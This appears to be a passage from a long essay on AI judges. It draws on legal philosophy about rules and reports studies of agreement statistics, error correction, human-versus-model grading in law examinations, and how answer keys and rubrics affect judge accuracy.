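Wittgenstein points out that mathematicians don't argue over whether somebody has added 2 correctly. Marking criteria lead to disputes much sooner. The standard example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes are. In Hart's view, a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. He later called this feature of rules their open texture. Vague words have it, and so do words that seemed precise until something new came along, as delivery robots did for "vehicle".

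Critics drew radical conclusions from the penumbra. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe their complaint that a definition applied literally could ban large battery-powered toy cars and let helicopters land. Hart replied, according to the notes, that a few doubtful applications don't make most applications doubtful. His reply fits the divided form of the view that criteria are enough, in which a cheap judge could handle the core and send the penumbra to somebody who knows the subject.

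The legal theorist Lon Fuller denied that a rule's words settle even the cases they plainly fit. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a group wants to put a working military truck there as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller thought we couldn't know whether the rule covered it without consulting the rule's purpose. If Fuller is right, an AI judge that only matches words can go wrong even where the words fit, and it won't be able to identify which cases to escalate. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are, and the memorial truck is an unusual one.

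### A judge that kept to the letter

An AI safety researcher reviewing thirty verdicts from AI judges by hand found one in which the user had asked about X, but the answer discussed Y instead and got it wrong. The judge noted this and said the answer had failed to address the user's question. But under its guidelines, it was checking for false claims about X, and the answer made none, so the judge passed it.

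This guideline isn't vague. An answer that never mentions X contains no false claims about X, just as the truck is a vehicle. The judge also showed no obvious lack of understanding, since it identified the failure and explained it, but it put the guideline above its own assessment. The pass is correct if the developer wanted to measure how often a model invents facts about X, and wrong if the developer wanted to measure how often users get a useful answer.

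The developer could add a line to the guidelines, or a third verdict for answers that miss the question. The researcher agreed that this would fix the case, but thought it would push the problem down a level, which is step 2 of the regress, and perhaps make it harder to see. In practice, a new line can still remove most errors of one kind, even if no list of lines removes them all.

The researcher also drew a conclusion about statistics. If a judge leans towards the letter, the failure rate it reports is a lower bound on the true rate, and if it leans towards the spirit, the reported rate is an upper bound. We can test this with some simple bookkeeping. Let T be the number of answers that really fail, m the number of these that the judge passes, and w the number of sound answers that it fails. The judge then reports

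R = T − m + w

failures, and R is a lower bound on T only when w is no larger than m.

Suppose 20 answers out of 100 should fail. A literal judge passes 8 of them because the guidelines don't mention their faults, so it reports only 12 failures. The researcher is right about this case. But a literal judge can also fail good work that takes an unexpected form, such as the forwards-and-backwards proof. If it fails 11 sound answers for this reason, it reports 23 failures, 3 too many. If it fails 8 sound answers instead, it reports 20, the correct total, even though 16 of its verdicts are wrong.

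The claim about the spirit has similar exceptions. A judge that goes by the purpose of a criterion may excuse an answer because the writer obviously meant the right thing, and so report too few failures. The meaning of "true" is also unclear here. If the purpose decides which answers fail, a judge that applied it without error would report the exact number of failures rather than an upper bound.

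The lower bound does hold in one common situation, when the guidelines list only faults, every listed fault is a failure, and the judge applies the list correctly. Then w is zero, and the judge may undercount failures but can't overcount them. The researcher is also right about the broader point that these errors lean in one direction. Grading more answers won't average them out, so a developer who publishes a failure rate should say which way the judge was told to err.

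### Choosing one reading of a contested word

With the missed question, the guideline's wording was clear and the problem was its purpose. Sometimes people also disagree about what the wording means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model encounters a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue such questions out. In OpenAI's scheme for grading political bias, for instance, the judge has to apply phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. The judge must choose a reading to return a score, and the score doesn't show that it made a choice.

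One of their examples is an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". An American judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer was an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced a no. A human judge would normally compare the possible definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, which a later court could criticise or overturn.

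Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss a test in which He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as a defect, and propose tightening the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects real disagreement among reasonable people, and that unanimity might be more worrying, because it would falsely suggest that only one reading was correct. The 85% figure doesn't show which view is right, because "humanity's benefit" is a highly contestable criterion, and some models may have had defensible readings of it while others misapplied it.

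People also settle the meaning of ambiguous words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that models differ because they are cheap enough to run everywhere with the same tendency, because users tend to take their output as final, and because nobody can appeal against it as they can against a court's ruling. These are good reasons for caution, but none concerns understanding. A model judge that understood every sense of "landscaping" would still reduce the ambiguity to a single answer if its prompt demanded a yes or a no.

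The remedies they discuss are mostly changes to procedure. In one, a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. This catches readings that shift with the wording, but it would miss a model that always favours the same contestable reading. Another remedy is to judge whether a new case is more like an example the policy allows or one it prohibits. The weakness of this method is one Kant saw in examples generally, which he thought seldom fit a rule exactly.

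### Human graders have the same gap

The regress applies to people as much as to machines. Kant's stumbling doctor is a person, and so is the pupil who writes 1004. Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact about a speaker fixes what she means, so if his argument ruled out AI judges, it would rule out human examiners too. Examiners plainly can mark scripts, so something enables them to get from a rule to its application, and the regress is no reason to think that a model couldn't have it too. Anyone who claims that models lack it would need separate evidence.

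The regress does count against the idea that a written standard is enough for grading. Whatever examiners put into a marking scheme, the marker adds something when applying it. What an AI judge adds comes from its training, which may explain why a few lines of criteria can be enough for one model and useless to another.

A defender of the view that judges need understanding can still argue that human markers have similar schooling and lives, so they tend to apply a rule in the same way even when they have no further reasons to give. Wittgenstein thought that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. A model has a very different history, so it might agree with people on all the usual cases and then disagree on one where no person would. This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about behaviour that people can test. In Wittgenstein's example, the teacher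 discovers how his pupil has understood "add 2" only by setting him work beyond 1000. A developer likewise has to test an AI judge on answers unlike those it has already marked well.

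## How the reliability of an AI judge is measured, and whether reliability is all that matters

On the instrumental view, all a developer needs to know about an AI judge is how often it is wrong when tested on unfamiliar answers. A pregnancy test doesn't understand pregnancy, but people rely on it because its makers tried it on many women whose condition they knew and counted the mistakes. If similar testing shows that an AI judge is rarely wrong, its verdicts are equally useful whether or not it understands the work. Even a mediocre judge can be useful, because we can often correct for errors whose rates we know. The view applies the same standard to people, so an examiner who understands the law perfectly but marks carelessly is a bad marker.

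All this depends on counting errors properly, and the simplest way of counting them is misleading.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. High raw agreement doesn't show that a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose human graders pass 90 of 100 outputs, and a judge passes all 100 because it passes everything, whatever the content. They still agree on 90% of the outputs.

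Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

We find the chance term by keeping each grader's pass rate but imagining that both assign verdicts at random. Both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

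Thakur and colleagues found the same problem when thirteen models judged answers to trivia questions. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of a model's answers but gave that model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. The researchers dropped kappa because of criticisms of its theory and measured agreement with Scott's pi instead. Pi works like kappa but pools the two graders' pass rates before calculating chance agreement, which gives −0.05 in the example above. One judge, Llama 3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

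A judge with a low score can still be useful. The string-matching program that accepts any response containing the reference answer had a pi of 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models tested almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match), because its mistakes affected all nine in much the same way. This is good evidence for the instrumental view, since the program plainly understands nothing and ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

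For marks on a scale, a near miss should count for more than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by squaring the gap between two marks:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose a teacher gives four essays the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4. One judge gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, and another gives them 4, 2, 3 and 1. Both judges match the teacher on two of the four essays and have an ordinary kappa of 0.33. But the first judge's average squared gap from the teacher's marks is 0.5, against 1.5 expected by chance, so its weighted kappa is 0.67. The second judge swapped the best essay with the worst, so its average squared gap is 4.5, against 2.5 expected by chance, and its weighted kappa is −0.8.

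### When the answers are alike

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can compare any number of judges at once. Lin uses a form of it that measures how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(judges) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. V(judges) is large when some judges are more generous than others, and V(rest) covers all other variation, such as one judge's dislike of a particular answer. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

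Because the ICC is a ratio, it can fall when the answers are closer in quality, even if the judges behave exactly as before. Suppose the two sources of disagreement together have a standard deviation of 5 marks. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 20 marks, the ICC is 400/425, or 0.94. If the quality has a standard deviation of only 5 marks, the ICC is 25/50, or 0.5.

This happened in Lin's experiment. On six questions for which the examining boards had published no more than a reference answer, the ICC was 0.466, while on the other groups of questions it was at least 0.94. The judges disagreed about as much on these six questions as on questions with detailed scales. The gap between the highest and lowest judge averaged 8% of full marks on the six and about 9% on the others. But the marks varied less from answer to answer on the six questions, with a standard deviation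 of about 4% of full marks instead of more than 20%. The ICC can't show whether those answers were equally good or whether the judges, lacking a scheme, couldn't tell them apart.

The judges' marks were also most repeatable on these six questions. As Lin remarks, a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable. Such a judge is reliable but not valid, because its marks are repeatable but don't reflect quality. Lin had no human graders to compare with, so he checked the two ends of the scale. The judges gave a blank answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings, and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. These results show that the judges don't pass everything, but not that an answer marked at 60% is better than one marked at 50%.

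Comparing a judge with people is better evidence of validity, but only if the people's marks are valid. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's marks and 0.96 for the average of all 17, so a judge that agrees moderately with one professor may be doing about as well as anyone could. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share. Nagl cites studies in which human grades rose with an answer's length, its legal jargon and the legibility of the handwriting. A judge that reproduced those grades perfectly would reproduce the biases too.

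### When correct work is rare

An overall error rate does not distinguish between accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work. The distinction matters most when nearly all submissions are wrong, as with attempts at hard mathematical problems.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones. It should accept about 45 correct proofs and 143 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 24% of the 188 proofs it accepts are correct. If half of the 1,000 proofs were correct, the same judge would accept about 525, and 86% of those would be correct.

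Agreement statistics also change with the base rate. The judge's kappa is 0.75 when half the proofs are correct but 0.33 when 5% are, although its error rates on correct and on wrong proofs are unchanged. In the second case, its raw agreement with the truth is 85%, lower than the 95% a judge would score by rejecting every proof. A kappa from one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful the judge will be on a set with a different share of correct work.

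The raw acceptance rate is also a poor estimate of the model's ability, because it suggests that the model proves 18.75% of the problems when it really proves 5%. But if we know the judge's two error rates, we can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true share of correct proofs, s the share of correct proofs the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong proofs it accepts. The observed acceptance rate is

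p = θs + (1 − θ)f

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.1875 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.05

which is the true figure. If every proof were wrong, the judge would still accept 15%, so only the remaining 3.75 points tell us anything about the model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They also show that raw scores flatter weak models and understate strong ones. For the judge in this example, the crossover comes when 60% of the proofs are correct.

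This is the strongest case for the instrumental view, since a judge that is wrong about three-quarters of the proofs it accepts can still give an exact score after correction. However, the correction recovers only the total, and any particular accepted proof still has a 24% chance of being correct.

### When the correction breaks

The denominator s − f is known as Youden's J. If a judge accepts correct and wrong proofs equally often, J is zero and the formula has no solution. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. When J is small, the formula magnifies measurement errors. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate.

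In practice, we also have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have graded. Suppose the 15% comes from a sample of 100 wrong proofs. The judge's real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. If it is 11%, the judge will accept about 150 of the 1,000 proofs, and the formula will give 0% as the share that are correct. If it is 20%, the formula will give 11%, more than double the true share. Small errors in f have such a large effect here because most of the proofs are wrong.

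These samples require human labour, which AI judges were supposed to save. Lee and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using the same number of human grades: measuring the judge's error rates, or grading some of the model's answers directly. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right at least 85% of the time before the first method can be more precise, even with unlimited AI verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

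The more serious problem is that the error rates may change. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. But those rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Gemma 4 31B judge the answers of two smaller models. On mathematics questions, J was similar for the two models' answers, at 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology questions it was 0.18 and 0.53. A developer who measured the error rates on one model and used them for both would therefore miscorrect the other model's score. In biology, one such comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. Measuring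 the rates separately for each model solves this but requires more human grading.

### Can a judge replace a grader?

These statistics don't establish how good a judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge is good enough. It compares the judge with each human grader in turn, and requires at least three graders and between 50 and 100 items.

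Suppose three reviewers give an answer 60, 50 and 70 marks, and the judge gives it 58. If we leave out the reviewer who gave 60, the other two average 60, so the missing reviewer is closer to their average than the judge is. If we leave out the reviewer who gave 50, the others average 65 and the judge is closer. The judge is also closer when we leave out the reviewer who gave 70. Repeating this for every answer shows how often the judge represents the remaining reviewers at least as well as the missing reviewer does.

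The judge beats a reviewer if a statistical test shows that its success rate is higher than the reviewer's rate minus an allowance, written ε. The allowance reflects the cost of hiring people and lets a judge win even if it is slightly worse than the reviewer. When there are several reviewers, a correction guards against wins by chance. The judge passes if the share of reviewers it beats, written ω, is at least half.

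Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to cases where different people grade different items. It replaces one human grade in each group with the judge's and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall. Models passed in about half of its trials on real data.

A German study, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), used the original test on law examinations, which even people find hard to grade consistently. Hufeld had earlier found that the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. *BenGER* used 45 solutions to legal cases. People had written 15 unaided and 15 with help from AI, and models had written the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The main AI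 judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and a detailed 100-point grading scheme.

| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers | 30 human-written answers | 15 model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Typical gap from the reviewers' average, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| How often it matched or beat the missing reviewer | 62% | 41% |
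| Share of reviewers beaten (ω) | 0.60 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on the human-written answers but failed it on the model-written ones. Of five other judges, only Claude Opus 4.7 passed on the human-written answers, and none passed on the model-written ones. The human reviewers agreed with one another about as well on the model-written answers as on the answers people wrote unaided, so confusion among the reviewers doesn't seem to explain the judges' failure.

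GPT-5.4-mini's average marks were within half a point of the reviewers' for both kinds of answer, because its marks that were too high cancelled out those that were too low, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

But the samples were small, and the test is harder to pass with fewer answers. On nine model-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini came closer than one reviewer 67% of the time, which didn't count as a win. On 21 human-written answers, it came closer than another reviewer 62% of the time, which did count. Nagl and colleagues warn that the passes are only a promising sign, since no judge passed securely when they resampled the data.

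Another of their judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, provides better evidence that errors depend on who wrote the answer. It marked human-written answers about 7 points higher than the reviewers did, and model-written answers about 18 points higher. Subtracting 7 points from every mark would still leave the model-written answers about 11 points too high.

### What makes error rates carry over

The main objection to the instrumental view is that an error rate describes a judge's verdicts on answers somebody has already checked, but we want to use the judge on answers nobody has checked. Understanding might be what makes that rate hold for unchecked answers. An examiner who knows why a legal argument has to engage with the facts of the case can notice when it doesn't, whoever wrote it. A judge without this understanding could do equally well on students' scripts by relying on features that usually accompany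 good work, such as correct terminology and a tidy structure, but its marks would go wrong once models began to produce those features in poor answers.

The German study doesn't show that its judges failed for this reason. Nagl and colleagues checked for one shallow habit, rewarding answers worded like the reference solution, and found that GPT-5.4-mini gave such answers less credit than the reviewers did. The judges may have had other shallow habits, or they may have had trouble with long answers.

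A defender of the instrumental view would reply that the developer should simply grade a sample of the new answers and measure again. Understanding does not guarantee stable marking either, as Hufeld's graders show. And in the behavioural sense, "the judge understands" is largely a prediction that its error rates will not get worse on changed cases, and more measurement can test that prediction.

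The reply works well when there is time to measure the judge's error rates first. It works less well when the judge supplies rewards for training, because nobody can grade the model's future answers in advance. The developer then needs some reason to expect the error rates to hold. The judge's understanding is one possible reason, but fixed rules can also provide one. A proof assistant such as Lean has no understanding, but nobody needs to measure its error rate again when a new model starts writing proofs, because its rules cover every proof in its language. So the objection is strongest for work that no such rules cover, like a legal opinion or an essay.

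### What the law expects of a grade

Examination law, as Nagl explains, treats a grade as the application of a stated standard to an answer rather than as a measurement, and the grader has to justify the result. Researchers in language technology usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade and test it by how well it agrees with that grade. An AI judge could predict every grade correctly and still not meet the legal requirement, if it couldn't give reasons or gave reasons unconnected with its marks.

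German law sets out what the standard requires in examinations that control entry to a profession. An examiner must apply the same standards to every script for a task, and may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong, even if it differs from the reference solution. If later reasoning goes wrong only because of an earlier error, the examiner may not penalise that error again. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, but not to a justification of every point. The courts treat a point scheme as an aid that the examiner may depart from, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that grading consists of applying a scheme.

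In the German study, GPT-5.4-mini's instructions included the rules about defensible alternatives and repeated penalties. But according to Nagl's survey, nobody has yet tested a grader of legal answers with alternative solutions or follow-on errors written to test it. A judge can quote a passage to support each mark, but Nagl points out that a quotation shows only where the passage is, not that it meets the criterion.

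Some legal requirements apply no matter how reliable an AI judge is. German examiners must read and evaluate each script themselves, and must reconsider the grade themselves if the candidate raises substantiated objections. European data protection law also restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific legislation. An examiner who adopts a model's grade without real review risks making such a decision. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require accuracy, logging and human oversight for systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Nagl concludes that current evidence supports using AI judges for benchmarks, to give students feedback and to assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when a grade counts towards a qualification.

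## Whether a judge must be able to do the task itself

Researchers can test whether grading takes understanding by having weaker and stronger models grade the same answers with the same standard, and then removing parts of the standard. If grading is only a matter of checking work against rules, a judge's own ability at the subject should stop mattering once it has the full standard, just as a clerk with the answer key should mark physics as well as a physicist would. If applying the standard takes understanding, better solvers should still be better judges, even with all of it available.

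### The Taiwanese examination experiment

Lin ran a direct test using 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects from Chinese to physics. Ten asked for short answers, ten for essays or other extended answers, and four for drawings, which the models described in words. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already extracted the questions and grading standards from the published papers.

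Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did the rest. Each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. All six configurations took the exam, then graded all six answer sheets, including their own, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each configuration graded the eight sheets of 24 questions three times, for a total of 3,456 verdicts.

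Lin used the same models to answer and to grade, and varied their effort in both roles. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort from low to high lifted its answers from 79% of full marks to 93%, but raising a judge's effort changed the average mark it gave by no more than 0.6% of full marks. Sonnet 5's answers didn't improve with effort, so the evidence that this examination could detect a difference in ability comes only from Luna.

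Which answer was being marked explained 95.6% of the variance in marks, and which judge marked it explained only 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from judges being harsher or kinder to particular answers. The first two figures slightly understate the judge's importance, because some of the 95.6% reflects differences in question difficulty that almost any judge would register, and the 0.2% covers only general leniency. Even if we attribute the 4.3% to the judges as well, their share stays below 5%.

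As a further check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the expensive models from the same two companies, graded every sheet once at each effort level. Their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by an average of 3.0% to 3.9% of full marks. Each cheap judge differed from the consensus of the other five by 2.3% to 4.2%, so the expensive judges agreed with the cheap ones about as closely as the cheap ones agreed with each other.

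But all six judge configurations earned at least 79% of the marks when they took the examination themselves. The experiment therefore shows that more ability adds little once a judge is competent, and it leaves open how a judge would mark an examination that it would fail.

It also had no human markers, and judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper type of grading model with three language models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. On 92 items that the cheaper model got wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

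Agreement among AI judges can hide a real dispute over how to mark an answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an example from a Thai bar examination. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave the answer 5.5 and Gemini gave it 6, while the three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The strictest examiner gave it 1 because the candidate had left out Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. All three AI judges noticed the omission too, but they still put the answer in the tier for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. They may have been right, since two of the examiners were more generous, but we can't tell from their agreement how many marks the omission should lose.

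### What the official answer contributed

Lin then removed parts of the grading standard. For the twelve questions with the most detailed schemes, the six cheap judges graded every sheet again, first without the criteria and then without the official answer as well. Removing the criteria barely changed reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.880 before and 0.888 after. Removing the official answer too cut the correlation to 0.628 and inflated the marks by about 7% of full marks. The judges' reasoning effort also mattered more without the official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks then differed from the original consensus by 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort.

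The loss varied by question. On a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could answer themselves, the six candidates' marks stayed about as far apart as before (108% and 102% of the original spread). On questions whose answers the judges could only look up in the key, the spread shrank to between 30% and 36% of the original. Lin writes that, without the standard, grading requires the judge to answer the question.

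The rules made no difference, which is a problem for the view that a judge works by following them. If an examination stores its examiners' judgement, nearly all the useful judgement here was in the answer key. The judges were comparing answers with that key, which may require less understanding than applying a criterion, or only a different kind.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that criteria are useless. The contrast between questions the judges could and couldn't work out rests on five questions, the only ones on which the candidates' marks differed much. Three of the twelve questions were also essay tasks with no official answer, so without the criteria the judges had only the question to go on. Removing the criteria changed little on these tasks because the judges had given the essays similar marks even with them. The six candidates' essay scores differed by no more than 4% of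 full marks, both with a 26-level scale and with no guidance. There were no human marks to show whether the essays really were that similar.

### Judges too small to use a standard

Lin's cheapest judge was still a capable model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller models, versions of the open model Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The judges picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better one is known, so guessing would score 50%. Some judges received a short rubric for the type of task, some a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and some neither, but these could reason before giving a verdict.

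| Judge and type of task | No help | Rubric | Reference answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, reasoning | 51.5% | 51.7% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning | 65.8% | 63.4% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% |
| 0.6 billion, safety | 47.8% | 44.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% |
| 1.7 billion, safety | 71.6% | 84.5% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| 4 billion, safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% |

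On reasoning tasks, neither the rubric nor the reference helped the smallest judge. A judge seems to need some ability before it can use a standard, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters and no reasoning seems to have too little. The two larger judges each gained about nine points from a reference, but every judge gained more from being able to work on the problem. This is evidence against the idea that the standard is what matters, though these standards were poor compared with those of a national examination, because the rubrics were general ones for a type of task and a model wrote the references.

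In the safety results, by contrast, the rubric helped the two larger judges more than reasoning did. It spelled out what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. A judge can't deduce exactly where a developer wants to draw these lines, because the developer has to choose them. Criteria may have mattered here and not in Taiwan because they help when they contain a decision that the judge couldn't have worked out or found in an answer key.

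### What it takes to recognise an equivalent answer

A judge with an answer key mainly has to decide whether two answers are the same. For short factual questions, this is close to a solved problem. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answer agreed with a human annotator on 98% of responses to questions with a single answer, and on over 99% of responses to questions with several answers. Long answers needn't be a problem either if they have a definite result. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two judges from different developers graded responses to a graduate economics examination, using the verified answer and a worked solution. The judges agreed on whether the response was correct in 2,572 of 2,634 cases.

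Matching gets harder when an answer contains more or less information than the key. Thakur and colleagues' human markers failed underspecified answers but were told to accept extra information as long as it was correct. If the key is "December 20", the answer "December 20, in Paris" passes only if Paris is right. Because the key doesn't mention Paris, the marker has to know where the event took place or find out.

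A judge that compares too literally will reject such answers. In a test of legal question-answering, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge given the official answer agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of responses and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Some of the rejected responses were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

A judge's own ability can matter even when it is given the right answer. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had judges with access to the right answers sort 330 responses into correct, incomplete and incorrect. On the strict measure of agreement with a human annotator, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.2% and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.7%. On a looser measure that treated correct and incomplete responses alike, both scored about 84%. The stronger model's advantage was apparently in telling complete responses from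 incomplete ones. Lin found no such advantage, but his weakest judges were far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and he compared judges with one another, not with people.

A judge's own knowledge can also make its grading less accurate. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the key regardless. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they changed the key from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, so a response naming Joyce John II should have passed. On science questions with keys swapped at random, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges were especially prone to reject responses that matched the new key. When the swapped key agreed with what the judge already believed, accuracy barely fell.

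A string-matching program would have made none of these mistakes. A language model also draws on what it learned in training, even when the task only requires comparing two pieces of text. Lee and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation and note that larger models were not consistently better. But in their results, newer models and models that reason seem to have much less trouble. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen 3 that lost 49 points on the science questions lost only 14 when it could reason first. It is also debatable whether a judge should accept Joyce John II, since many human markers would ask whether the key had a misprint.

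A reference answer can be correct but incomplete, so a judge that relies on it may reject other right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference were too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too strict on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that annotators found factually correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with facts retrieved from elsewhere gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

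A reference may not help a judge evaluate open-ended work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well a judge could find errors in summaries of articles. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sound and faulty sentences, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with only a human-written reference summary, and 0.565 with neither. The reference summary didn't help because a good summary can include things that another good summary leaves out. On questions with one correct answer, a reference raised the score from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer to such a question simply repeats the reference. Lin's result about official answers should therefore hold for questions with a definite answer, but there is little reason to extend it to summaries or stories.

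### Judging without a key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges grade responses to questions they can't answer themselves, a case missing from the Taiwanese experiment. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts graded each of the 1,200 responses three times. Five of the models then judged responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

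One of the finance questions asks how a lease affects a business's accounts for 2023. The business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. Under the simplified treatment that accounting rules allow for such leases, the $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of this, so it records the other $4,875 as an accrued expense. A judge with the worked answer can look for $7,875 and $4,875. Without it, the judge has to know the rule and do the sums, and a tidy response that reports an expense of $3,000 might look sensible.

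On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, using its own answers as references cut its agreement with the experts in pairwise grading from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16. References written by people restored most of the lost agreement. With a human reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than the larger GPT-4o without one. The right reference made the same questions gradable, so although they may be harder for everyone to grade, that can't be the main reason for the drop.

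Whether the reference was right mattered much more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them, and 0.69 with human-written ones. With a deliberately wrong reference, agreement fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference at all. These judges evidently followed wrong keys, which GPT-4o's successors and contemporaries sometimes refused to do in the swapped-key experiment. The wrong references here kept the style of the originals and changed a step or a figure, whereas the key "Joyce John II" in that experiment was absurd. Lee and colleagues likewise found that judges followed plausible wrong keys more readily than random ones.

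Wrong reference answers are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues checked the ones GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' method supplies these references by default. A judge that writes its own reference answers can avoid being swayed by someone else's mistakes, but its own mistakes can still mislead it.

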